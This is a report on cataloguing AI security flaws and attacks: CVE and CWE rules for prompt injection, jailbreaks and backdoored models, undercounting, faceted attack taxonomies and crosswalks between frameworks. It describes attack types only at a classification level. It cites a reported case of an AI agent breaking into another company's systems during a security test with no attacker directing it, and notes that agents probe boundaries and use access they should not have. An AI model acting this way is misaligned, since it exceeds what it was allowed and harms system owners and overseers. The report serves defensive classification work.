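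CVE numbers suit AI flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws. For example, a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, could let an attacker steal the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record in GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists the affected versions and some unaffected ones, including 17.6.5, so a GitLab customer could check its version and update if needed.

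Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability must be exploitable and harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something, or allow someone to violate a security policy. CNAs assign CVE numbers, and many are companies numbering flaws in their own products. CNAs must not refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. They should also assign one whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a patch does not by itself exclude an AI flaw from CVE.

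Jailbreaks are less suitable for CVE records. A safety filter that tries to recognise forbidden requests will sometimes fail, and under the CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not usually count as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and sends them to separate reporting channels.

Malicious models can also fall outside CVE because its rules exclude general-purpose code written to be malicious, which probably includes the models that ReversingLabs found. The rules do allow a CVE number for a legitimate product that an attacker has modified, for instance by adding a backdoor. For most malicious model files, a hash or another indicator would be more useful than a CVE number, because the remedy is to avoid the file rather than update it.

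The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE number to an individual model is usually a mistake, because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses it. If a pickle file runs malicious code, for example, NVIDIA would assign the number to the framework that loaded it. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the CVE Program's AI working group similarly emphasised, while drafting guidance on when to assign numbers, that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

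This approach assigns repairs to the developers who can make them, but it helps less when many applications share a model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, points out that some flaws affect several models or providers at once, and that existing arrangements lack precedents for many cases specific to machine learning.

Suppose ten companies build assistants on the same model, and one hostile prompt works against all of them. Under the CVE rules for products that rely on another product's functions, the number of CVE IDs depends on whether the model can be used securely. If it can, each vulnerable assistant should get its own ID, and if it can't, all ten share one. When a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is unsure, it should assign separate IDs. The same discovery could therefore add one or ten to the CVE count, depending on whether prompt injection is a mistake by application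 developers or an unavoidable property of the model.

Companies also differ in whether they assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services. In November 2026 Amazon published a CVE record for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted AI coding agent, that could have let an attacker run commands in a customer's workspace. According to the copy of the record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, Amazon had already dealt with the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. The CVE rules allow both policies, but comparing the two companies' CVE totals could make OpenAI's services look safer than they are.

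### Flaws that appear only some of the time

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a hostile prompt works 10% of the time. A company that checks a report of it by trying the prompt five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and could reject a correct report. It would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the prompt work at least once.

Repairs are also hard to describe. If the developer retrains the model and the attack's success rate falls from 10% to 1%, an attacker who can try hundreds of times will still get through. Calling the retrained model the "fixed version" would be misleading, but treating it as unchanged would ignore a real improvement. A better record would give the success rate, the number of attempts, the model version and the settings.

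*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 report by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, recommends large-scale behavioural tests for this reason. It also calls for clear criteria for fitting AI weaknesses into existing systems for managing vulnerabilities.

Failures by agents are further from what CVE was designed for. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. This is too general, because the agent may have exploited an ordinary flaw that could have its own CVE number. But the agent's decision to exploit that flaw is an event, and vulnerability databases don't record events.

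### Recent changes to CVE and CWE

The current CVE rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The revision clarified the passage on imperfect detection techniques, which matters for AI filters. It also requires CNAs to accept requests for CVE numbers without imposing terms that hinder publication of a record. A company that insists on such terms loses the right to decide first whether to assign a number, and the researcher can ask another CNA. This could help researchers whose findings would otherwise stay confidential.

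CWE, which groups flaws by type, has changed more. In April 2026 it added a collection of weaknesses relevant to AI. The CWE Program's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 entries, of which only four are specific to AI:

- failing to handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- failing to check a generative model's output (CWE-1426)
- building prompts in a way that lets a language model confuse users' input with developers' instructions (CWE-1427)
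- choosing settings that make a generative model produce too many errors (CWE-1434).

The other 13 are general weaknesses such as command injection and missing authorization. None of the 17 is specifically about data poisoning or model extraction. The CWE Program acknowledges that AI attacks are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses behind them, partly because much recent research has focused on attacks.

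Version 5.0 of CWE, released on 28 October 2026, lets an entry show the stage of an AI system's life cycle at which a weakness arises. It also lets editors mark two weaknesses as overlapping, according to the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026). That mark would at least warn an analyst choosing between similar labels that another might fit.

Better categories help only if people use them. The GitLab record used CWE-1427 in February 2025, but EchoLeak's record, published that June, used the general class for command injection, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss the best-known prompt injection flaw. The problem is also common in open-source software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories and finds that their metadata doesn't explicitly indicate whether a language model was involved.

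Researchers who count AI flaws have to decide which flaws qualify. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents identified roughly 2,000 (1.57%) as relevant to AI. Fewer than 700 (0.52% of all records) involved adversarial attacks on AI, and the rest of the AI-relevant records were conventional flaws in software that AI systems depend on.

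*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a TrendAI report from the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI vulnerabilities in 2025 (4.42% of that year's CVE records), many more than Maugeri found in the whole period. Its categories include tools for language models and software for machine learning and graphics chips. This count is more relevant to a company estimating how much software it will have to update, while Maugeri's narrower count is more relevant to a researcher studying attacks on models.

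### Rare, unseen or unreported?

A CVE record doesn't show that anyone has exploited the flaw. CISA's assessments of both EchoLeak and the Kiro flaw gave their exploitation status as "none". An attack, meanwhile, can be missing from the databases because it is rare, because victims don't notice it, or because those who notice it don't report it. Here is an invented example of two attacks:

| | Copying a model through ordinary queries | Shutting down a chatbot |
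|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a year | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attacks that victims notice | 50 | 20 |
| Attacks that victims make public | 10 | 10 |

A database that captured every public report would contain ten of each, although the first attack was 50 times as common.

For some kinds of attack, the available evidence can't show whether they are rare or just go unnoticed. Sophos found no evidence of anyone using data poisoning in a real attack. It could be rare, since the attacker needs a way to get material into the training data. But a model with a backdoor can pass its tests, so victims might not have noticed.

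Other events are known to the people involved but absent from public databases. Krell notes that an agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published", and Muncaster cites the Linux Foundation's observation that organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally. Company programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws can also be private, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, could not measure the private ones. It also notes that companies may accept reports of AI flaws under general terms that don't mention AI.

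Each explanation would need its own test. Scanning a random sample of public model files would help show how common malicious ones are. A company could stage known attacks on its own systems to find out how many its security team notices. A confidential survey could estimate how many attacks companies detect but never disclose.

The existing records can still show that a type of attack has happened outside a laboratory, and a list of confirmed, distinct attacks gives a minimum for how many have occurred. The AIID total doesn't give a minimum, because it includes accidents and alleged harms. None of the counts can show that a type of attack with no entries is rare, or that the type with the most entries is the most common.

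Trends are especially hard to interpret in 2026 because people are finding more flaws of every kind. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 new CVE records for the year, up 45.6% from 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Participants at a July forum on using AI to discover vulnerabilities stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean greater risk (CVE Program, 2026). If Gamblin is right, recorded flaws in AI products could rise by 45% in 2026 without increasing as a share of all CVE records, even if attackers exploited no more of them.

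## What must a coherent attack taxonomy do?

Even if companies reported every attack on their AI systems, nobody could combine the reports reliably unless analysts sorted them in the same way. Computer security had this problem long before language models. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, complained that organisations gathered a lot of security information but couldn't compare much of it, because each used its own terms. Longstaff worked at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center had handled internet security incidents since 1988, and the two researchers drew on its records. They judged earlier taxonomies by six criteria:

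- Mutually exclusive: the categories don't overlap, so each case belongs in only one.
- Exhaustive: the categories together cover every possible case.
- Unambiguous: the definitions are clear enough that an analyst has no doubt where a case belongs.
- Repeatable: different people who classify the same case get the same result.
- Accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them.
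- Useful: the categories give some insight into the subject.

Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of these criteria, especially when the information is imprecise or uncertain. Reports of attacks on AI are often both. Some of the criteria also conflict with one another.

### Which criteria can a taxonomy of AI attacks meet?

Mutual exclusivity is the hardest requirement to meet, because most attacks take several steps and each step may belong in a different category. Howard and Longstaff criticized a list of 24 terms from a computer crime handbook for this reason. The terms also overlapped, since a virus can contain a logic bomb (code that does its damage when a set condition is met). "Prompt injection" and "jailbreak" overlap in a similar way, because an attacker can use an injected prompt to get a model past its restrictions.

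A tie-break rule can force exclusivity. In Howard and Longstaff's own scheme, some categories of attack tool contain others, such as toolkits, which include scripts. They told analysts to record only the highest category used. That gives each attack one label, but a later reader can't find all the attacks that involved a script. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for incident response teams, instead states that it is "not an exclusive taxonomy" and that an incident may need several classifications.

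A taxonomy with broad categories can easily be exhaustive. Nearly every attack corrupts information, leaks it or makes a service unavailable, but Howard and Longstaff thought that so few categories gave little insight. An "other" category also makes any taxonomy exhaustive, but they criticised an earlier taxonomy of software flaws for relying on one, because it suggested that the named categories were incomplete.

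An "other" category is probably worth including in a taxonomy of AI attacks. Attackers' methods change quickly, and without it analysts have to choose a poor match. One study, for example, seems to have filed a drone attack under attacks that run up a victim's computing bills. Maintainers can also track how often analysts use "other". If it rises from 2% of cases to 15% in a year, the taxonomy probably needs a new category. "Unknown" should be a separate option for cases where the analyst lacks the facts to classify the attack.

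Repeatability tends to fall as a taxonomy becomes more detailed. Two analysts who agree that an attack was prompt injection may still disagree about which of six subtypes it was. Trusted Introducer therefore advises organisations to exchange only the main categories and to treat the subcategories as examples.

Repeatability also depends on what evidence the analysts have. An AI company with full logs and a victim without them could classify the same attack differently, even if both followed the definitions. A fair test of repeatability would give all analysts the same evidence.

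A taxonomy's designers can't guarantee that others will accept it. Howard and Longstaff thought that a careful list based on real cases could meet the first four criteria and still not be widely accepted, because its categories weren't intuitive and had no structure connecting them. A taxonomy's usefulness also depends on who is using it. A developer wants to know which weakness to repair, a security team wants to know what the attacker did, and an insurer wants to know what was lost. A single set of exclusive categories can't be organized around all of these at once.

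### A tree or a set of facets

A tree-shaped taxonomy places each case on one path from a broad category to a narrow one, so its designers have to choose which attribute to divide by first. If they divide attacks by target asset and then by method, an analyst who wants every case of poisoning has to search several branches.

A faceted taxonomy classifies attacks using a separate question for each attribute, which keeps the number of terms small. With five questions and six possible answers to each, users have to learn 5 × 6 = 30 terms, which can describe 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A tree that gave each combination its own place would need 7,776 final categories.

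When attackers invent a new method, the maintainers add one term to the faceted scheme, but in the tree, if method is the last question, they have to add it at the end of 6⁴ = 1,296 branches. Real trees avoid this by leaving out most combinations, but then some attacks have no exact place.

Howard and Longstaff's scheme was in effect faceted, describing an incident with seven blocks: attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, unauthorised result and objective. The blocks contain 45 terms, which make 258,720 combinations. Many of these are impossible or unlikely, such as logging in to a cable, and Howard and Longstaff acknowledged this for actions and targets.

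Each added facet gives analysts another chance to disagree. If two analysts agree on each of seven facets 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But they can still use the facets they agree on. For example, analysts who disagree about who carried out an attack can still count it as data poisoning.

A tree is quicker to use, and its single label fits easily into an alert. The two designs can also be combined. The "method" facet could contain a small tree, such as the techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, so an analyst who isn't sure of the sub-technique can record only the technique.

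### A small scheme and three tests

The following scheme has seven facets and 28 terms, which give 13,500 combinations. These counts exclude "other" and "unknown", which every facet should also allow where they make sense.

| Facet | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what started it? | Outside attacker; insider; AI agent that no attacker directed |
| Target asset | What did it affect directly? | Training data; model; users' data; connected tools; ordinary computer systems |
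| Stage | What stage was the AI system at? | Data collection; training; testing; operation |
| Method | How did it happen? | Evasion; poisoning; prompt injection; repeated queries; break-in |
| Effect | What damage is known? | Unauthorised access; loss of confidentiality; loss of integrity; loss of availability; none |
| AI autonomy | What did an AI decide? | Nothing; minor details; the main steps |
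| Evidence | How well established is it? | Theoretical; demonstrated; observed |

Two invented cases and a real one show where the scheme works and where it needs more rules. In the first, a competitor copies a company's model by sending it millions of ordinary queries. In the second, an engineer finds that someone has planted altered records in a public dataset that nobody has yet trained a model on. In the real case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test, with no human attacker directing it (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

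| Facet | Stolen model | Poisoned dataset | OpenAI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Outside attacker | Unknown | AI agent that no attacker directed |
| Target asset | Model | Training data | Ordinary computer systems |
| Stage | Operation | Data collection | Testing |
| Method | Repeated queries | Poisoning | Break-in |
| Effect | Loss of confidentiality | None, or loss of integrity | Unauthorised access |
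| AI autonomy | Unknown | Unknown | The main steps |
| Evidence | Observed | Observed | Observed |

A competitor could steal a model by querying it or by breaking into a server and copying the model file. The methods differ, but the asset and effect are the same. An analyst could count both cases as model theft while seeing that the first calls for limits on queries and the second for better protection of the server.

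The poisoned dataset is harder to classify because analysts could reasonably disagree about its effect. One might record a loss of integrity because somebody altered the data, while another might record no effect because no model has learned from it. The scheme therefore needs a rule, such as "record the effect on the AI system, not on the asset", which would make the answer "none". It also needs to define "observed", since the engineer observed the planting but nobody has shown that the altered records would change a model's behaviour.

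The "actor" category needs an option for an agent that acts without an attacker, as in the OpenAI case. Howard and Longstaff define an attacker as an individual and an attack as a series of intentional steps, so their scheme would not count the case as an attack. Their "autonomous agent" category is a type of tool and covers programs such as viruses and worms. An analyst who chose it for OpenAI's agent because of the name would classify the agent as an attacker's tool but have no attacker to name. A separate option lets analysts keep such cases in the same database and still exclude them from a count of attacks.

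"Stage" is also ambiguous in this case, because OpenAI's agent was being tested while Hugging Face's systems were in normal operation. Another rule could settle this: if an AI system caused the event, record that system's stage.

Even with these rules, an attack can have more than one answer to the same question. It can damage both confidentiality and integrity, so "effect" should allow several answers. An attack that involves several methods needs one record per step, with a shared number linking the records. For EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, the scheme would at least let analysts record both "prompt injection" as the method and "loss of confidentiality" as the effect, rather than choose between them.

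### What a scheme needs in practice

Good categories are hard to use if their names and numbers keep changing. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999), an early paper on CVE, argued for names that anyone can share and that are independent of the different perspectives on a vulnerability. An attack taxonomy needs similarly stable identifiers. If the maintainers drop or split a category, they should retire its number rather than reuse it for another category, as the OWASP lists do with their numbered positions.

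Each release also needs a version number and a record of changes. When MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two, that record allowed analysts to connect old results with new ones.

The scheme should be machine-readable. For example, the *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, defines a 30-field record for incident reports, with separate fields for severity, type of harm, intentionality and the AI's level of autonomy. This is close to a faceted design, but most of the fields are optional. If the "intentionality" field is empty, users can't tell from the record whether the reporter didn't know the answer or skipped the question.

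Published coding rules deal with cases like the poisoned dataset. They should give examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category, and specify what to do when two categories fit. The maintainers then need to test whether coders who follow the rules agree, using kappa or a similar measure, and publish the results for each facet, because an overall figure could hide a facet on which coders hardly agree.

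Finally, each entry needs a label showing whether attackers have used the attack, researchers have demonstrated it, or it is only theoretical. ATLAS's maturity levels are similar, although they count laboratory results as "feasible" and have no level for a purely theoretical attack. Individual cases need the label too, so that nobody counts demonstrations as real attacks.

### Three proposals

Several groups have proposed new schemes for AI. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* is the most detailed of the three discussed here. Hernan Huwyler of IE Law School in Madrid wrote *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* to help companies estimate financial losses. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024, since revised), Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues propose a form for reporting AI security incidents.

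| Requirement | Cisco's framework | Huwyler's taxonomy | Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A tree | A two-level list | Separate fields, much like facets |
| Stable identifiers | Yes, but some have two names | None in the paper | Yes, with some numbering errors |
| Versions | Regular updates promised | Updated lists online | Revised paper, no version scheme described |
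| Machine-readable form | Planned extension of STIX | Mapping files online | Through a planned ETSI standard |
| Coding rules | Definitions, but no rule for overlaps | No rule for overlaps | A description of nearly every field, mostly with examples |
| Tested agreement | None reported | None reported | Yes, on five incidents |
| Mark for strength of evidence | None in the published list | None, though each entry needs documented evidence | None, but incidents and vulnerabilities are separate |
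| Place for the OpenAI case | No obvious one | No obvious one | Not yet, because it leaves out agents |

#### Cisco

Cisco released its framework in December 2025, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, each with an identifier. The stolen model fits under Model Extraction, which has a subtechnique for stealing a model through queries. The poisoned dataset could go under either Training Data Poisoning, within the objective "feedback loop manipulation", or Corrupted Third-Party Data, within "sabotage".

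The tree itself causes some of this trouble. Cisco places each technique under one main objective while acknowledging that techniques often serve several. For example, Detection Evasion is under "supply chain compromise", although it can help with nearly every other objective. The top level also mixes goals an attacker might have ("surveillance"), methods ("jailbreak") and the kinds of data involved ("multi-modal risks").

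The identifiers are a good idea, but the launch report uses some of them inconsistently. In the main text, OB-002 refers to data theft and OB-005 to "system manipulation", but in the appendix they refer to jailbreaks and "persistence". Two techniques, AITech-1.3 and AITech-7.3, also change names. A company that received an alert citing only OB-002 wouldn't know whether the attacker had stolen data or bypassed a model's restrictions.

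The framework does cover some events without an attacker, since it lists hallucinations among its categories of harmful content. But these are subtechniques under "attacker goals", which is an odd heading for errors that no attacker caused. The OpenAI case has no obvious place in the December 2025 version, although Cisco planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*. The framework's web page is headed with the name of AI Defense, a security product that Cisco sells. In February 2026 Cisco announced that the product would map its findings to the framework, as it already did for schemes from NIST, MITRE and OWASP. A vendor has a reason to favour categories that its product can detect, though this doesn't make the categories wrong. Cisco's comparison of frameworks also deserves some caution, because Cisco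 rates its own framework "yes" on all seven dimensions and gives no other scheme more than one "yes".

#### Huwyler

Unlike NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, Huwyler's list of threats includes failures without an attacker, such as biased decisions and models that become less accurate as the world changes. Huwyler also links each of the list's nine domains to types of loss, which could help a company decide how much money to set aside.

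But the categories overlap. The stolen model could be an "extraction attack" in the adversarial domain or "model extraction" in the intellectual property domain. A model tampered with before release could be a "tainted open-source model" under poisoning or a "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain. Two companies could therefore put the same loss in different domains, and their estimates for each domain would not be comparable.

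Huwyler's main evidence is that the taxonomy fitted all 133 incidents in a sample from the AI Incident Database. This tests only whether the taxonomy is exhaustive, and the test isn't very strict, because the paper doesn't report a second coder or any rule for deciding that an incident didn't fit. The later OpenAI case is a harder test because nobody was misusing the agent, and the domain for unreliable outputs covers false, illogical or unsafe content, not break-ins.

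The paper also describes the 133 incidents in its test inconsistently. The methods section dates them from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common problems. The results section dates them from May to November 2025 and reports misuse at 61%, unreliable outputs at 27% and few cases of bias.

Even if the second version is right, the 61% is hard to interpret because the misuse domain combines different kinds of activity. It includes prompt injection, which is an attack on AI; deepfakes, which are usually attacks using AI; and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, which may not be an attack.

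The paper isn't tied to a product, and Huwyler published the taxonomy under an open licence. Huwyler works on AI governance at the consultancy Capgemini Invent, but declares no conflict of interest.

#### Bieringer and colleagues

Bieringer and colleagues' reporting form comes closest to meeting the practical requirements. They asked 12 experts what an incident report should contain, then revised the form after trying it on 16 incidents. It covers much of what public databases usually lack: the exact model version, the sources of its data, weights and code, who had access to what, and which security measures were in place.

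They record vulnerabilities and incidents separately and link them. If one hostile prompt works against ten companies' assistants, the database could hold one vulnerability linked to ten incidents, so a reader can count either. The poisoned dataset would be a vulnerability, because their definition of an incident requires harm. So would EchoLeak, which has no known victim.

Theirs is also the only one of the three proposals with a published test of agreement. Three of the researchers independently tagged five incidents and compared their tags using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tags by the number of different tags used. The average score was 0.71, which is what two coders would get if they each used six tags and had five in common (5/7). Scores for individual incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78.

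This is encouraging, especially as the three products that labelled threats with ATT&CK shared only 12.5% of their labels on a roughly similar measure. But five incidents is a small sample, and the coders had helped design the form. The Jaccard index also doesn't correct for chance, as kappa does. The coders disagreed most about types of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, so outsiders without training might do worse. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, and the researchers recommend using language models only to support human coders.

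Some early reviewers found the form bureaucratic, or thought it asked for facts that reporters wouldn't know or want to share. The researchers respond that people don't have to use the whole form, but they haven't settled which fields should be compulsory. If companies leave out different fields, their reports will again be hard to compare. The numbering also needs correcting, because the hardware field is V2.8 in the text and V3.8 in the table.

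The form doesn't yet cover attacks that use AI or incidents involving agents, although the team is consulting another 20 experts about agents. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security or AI products, including Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft. Others come from universities, non-profits and Germany's federal information security agency. The form doesn't depend on any company's product.

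It may also have the best chance of wide acceptance. Bieringer and colleagues report that ETSI chose their proposal in late 2025 as the basis for a standard. That standard is probably the "security container" listed as the third part of the series in ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), since the second part, a 30-field record, is based on work by the OECD. ETSI separated the two after finding that people who report on AI safety and AI security need different information. According to NIST, the international standards body ISO is drafting a minimum set of facts for AI incident reports, also based on the OECD's work.

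Even with a standard form, a database would need a way to match reports that classify the same attack under different frameworks. Bieringer and colleagues used categories from their own earlier research in the field for attack type, but they let reporters use any framework. Two companies could therefore fill in the form correctly for the same attack, one with a NIST number and the other with an ATLAS technique.

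## Is one shared taxonomy better than several linked ones?

There are two ways to deal with mismatched labels. Everyone could adopt the same taxonomy, or organisations could keep their own and rely on crosswalks, which are tables that translate one taxonomy's categories into another's. The argument for a shared taxonomy has four steps:

1. Defenders need to combine reports from different organisations.
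2. They can only combine reports that use common categories.
3. Translating between categories loses information.
4. A common scheme would therefore improve defence.

The first step has good evidence behind it. The others need qualifying, the last one most of all.

### Two expensive feeds with little in common

Defenders need to combine reports because even the best-equipped organisations see only part of what attackers do. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) measured this for two leading threat intelligence vendors. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences stop customers from sharing the data with researchers. One team member got access by interning at an organisation that subscribed to both.

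The researchers compared the indicators each vendor had published between 2013 and 2018 for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. On average, 2.8% of network addresses, 4.0% of internet domains and 2.5% of file hashes appeared in both feeds. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for network addresses. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the slower vendor published it more than a month later on average.

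A customer with one feed would have missed nearly everything in the other, so the first step of the argument looks sound. But the study also suggests that vocabulary wasn't the main problem, because a file hash is the same string of characters in every feed, whatever the vendor calls the attacker.

The researchers needed a common vocabulary to find the 22 groups. They used a list of aliases kept by the security researcher Florian Roth, but could match only about 30% of the indicators to a group on the list. A mistake in the list could also have led them to compare two different groups. However, they also compared the feeds from late 2018 without using group names. The second vendor's feed contained 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first vendor's feed contained 1.3% of the second's. Better names would not have added indicators to either feed, because the vendors had collected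 mostly different indicators.

*Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat's study of a large sharing community during the COVID-19 pandemic, also shows the value of new data. It reports that existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. About three quarters of the pandemic-related domains were new to those systems, and defenders could block them without agreeing on a taxonomy.

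Both studies concern ordinary cyberattacks. Missing data could be an even bigger problem for attacks on AI, since outsiders can't inspect an AI company's logs.

### Mapping hacking groups' names instead of merging them

Anyone who wants to count attacks by group or type needs common categories, but these don't have to come from a single taxonomy. For example, security companies use different names for the same hacking group. CrowdStrike calls one Russian group Cozy Bear, Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard, Palo Alto Networks calls it Cloaked Ursa, and Mandiant, which Google bought, called it APT29.

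In June 2025 CrowdStrike and Microsoft announced that they would map their names for threat groups to each other without merging them. Their analysts had already matched more than 80 groups. CrowdStrike argued that a universal standard "is not practical and may not be possible", since companies see different parts of an attacker's activity and analyse it differently. Microsoft also ruled out a single standard in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*, and named Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks as future contributors.

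A hacking group's name stands for a theory about who carried out a set of intrusions, and the theory can change. Analysts once attributed all intrusions involving a program called Winnti to a "Winnti Group", then discovered that several groups used the program. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) give this example in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, which studies the effect of combining many published mappings between names. They collected 3,287 names and eight mappings, and put two names in the same cluster if any mapping linked them, directly or through other names.

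This produced 977 clusters. Most looked reasonable, with 62% containing a single name and 90% containing four or fewer. But the largest contained 520 names, all joined to a set of groups historically associated with China's military. When Roa and colleagues inspected the largest clusters, they found plain errors, as well as names linked through shared tools, temporary labels and overlapping operations. A single bad link between two correct clusters of 20 names each creates 20 × 20 = 400 false pairs.

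Crosswalks between AI taxonomies could fail in the same way. Suppose one crosswalk links prompt injection to jailbreaks because the two overlap, another links jailbreaks to misuse, and a third links misuse to deepfakes. Software that followed all three links would treat a hidden instruction in an email as equivalent to a faked video.

Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* argues for a single public standard for naming hacking groups. It points out that NATO has common designations for aircraft and missiles, and doctors have the International Classification of Diseases. It attributes the absence of such a standard to a lack of will, partly because a name like Wicked Panda is good marketing for the company that coined it.

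The disease codes are a weak precedent for naming groups but a better one for classifying attacks, because doctors can agree on what measles is without agreeing on who infected whom. Companies can likewise agree on a definition of prompt injection without showing each other any logs, but they have to compare evidence to establish that Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard are the same group. Roa and colleagues consider the need to share this private evidence the fundamental obstacle to a naming standard. A taxonomy of AI attacks would face that obstacle much less, so the 2025 decision is only weak evidence against one. The decision does show that companies can connect their reports while keeping their own categories.

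Mappings also need maintenance. In July 2026 Google replaced its old names with two-word ones, changing APT29 to Ice Relic, for example (*Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). Google had joined the mapping effort a year earlier, but TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't mention the effort. Google did publish a table of old and new names, and it keeps other vendors' aliases searchable on its platform. But anyone using the March version of Microsoft's mapping list (2026) would have to add the new names.

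### The arithmetic of translation

Crosswalks can connect every pair of frameworks directly, or they can connect each framework to a hub, which is a common scheme. Connecting every pair of n frameworks takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, so eight frameworks need 28. With a separate hub, they need eight. Adding a ninth framework would take eight more crosswalks with direct connections and one more with a hub.

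Whether frameworks are linked in pairs or to a hub matters most when they change. Each monthly release of ATLAS could mean checking seven crosswalks with pairwise links, but only one with a hub.

The hub's disadvantage is that every report needs two translations, from the first framework to the hub and from the hub to the second framework. If each translation preserves the right label 90% of the time and errors are independent, the hub would preserve 81% of labels (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% for a direct crosswalk.

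Errors at the two steps may well be correlated, because an unusual attack is likely to be hard to translate both times. The hub preserves 90% of the labels if the same 10% of reports fail at both steps, and 80% if entirely different reports fail at each. The 81% figure is close to the worst case for two steps that are each 90% accurate.

Each translation into or out of the hub might also be more than 90% accurate. If each were about 95% accurate, going through the hub would match a direct crosswalk, because 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Maintainers might reach that accuracy if they had eight tables to check instead of 28.

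A hub causes a worse problem when it lacks a distinction that other frameworks share. NIST and version 20 of ATT&CK both separate direct from indirect prompt injection, while OWASP's list for language-model applications has one entry for both. If OWASP's list were the hub, a NIST report of indirect injection would always reach an ATT&CK user as prompt injection of an unknown kind, even with careful translators. A direct crosswalk from NIST to ATT&CK could keep the distinction. To avoid such losses, the hub would need every distinction that any two frameworks share, and it could grow into the large common taxonomy it was meant to make unnecessary.

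*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares an international standard, NIST's risk management framework and the EU's AI Act, criticises most existing crosswalks for neglecting differences, such as legal status, that determine when a mapping "silently fails". For example, a crosswalk that matched a legal duty to similar voluntary guidance could lead a company to think it had complied with the law when it had only followed the guidance.

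A crosswalk can limit these errors by recording whether the first category in each link is the same as the second, broader, narrower or only overlapping, and which release of each framework it covers. Software could then block any chain that joins two "overlapping" links, which would have prevented the one from prompt injection to deepfakes.

Automation may make the number of crosswalks less important, since software can draft a mapping much faster than a committee can, but people would still have to check it. *SMSI* (2026), a system that infers ATT&CK techniques from CVE records, treats each inference as a hypothesis until someone has validated it against the design and purpose of the system at risk.

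Translation also loses information only if somebody discards the original. If a record keeps the reporter's own label and a short description next to the translated label, a later analyst can correct a mistake. The 19% of labels lost through the hub would then be wrong in an automatic count, but anyone who read the reports could recover them.

### Would common categories improve defence?

A shared taxonomy removes the need to translate between schemes, but analysts can still apply it differently, as the conflicting ATT&CK labels in security products showed. Some of the error that a crosswalk seems to introduce may therefore come from inconsistent labeling, which also happens with a single taxonomy.

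It's also unclear how much defenders would use better labels. *Decoding The Naming Game*, the research firm Forrester's assessment of the hacking-group mapping, argues that security teams rarely act on a group's name. They care more about indicators, the attacker's techniques, and whether the attack is relevant to their technology, region or industry. Attack categories are easier to act on than group names, because a label like "indirect prompt injection" at least suggests which defences to check.

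For a rough comparison of missing reports with poor labels, suppose attackers hit 1,000 AI systems in a year and the victims share 50 reports.

| Change | Reports shared | Labels preserved | Correctly labelled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: a hub with 81% accuracy | 50 | 81% | About 40 |
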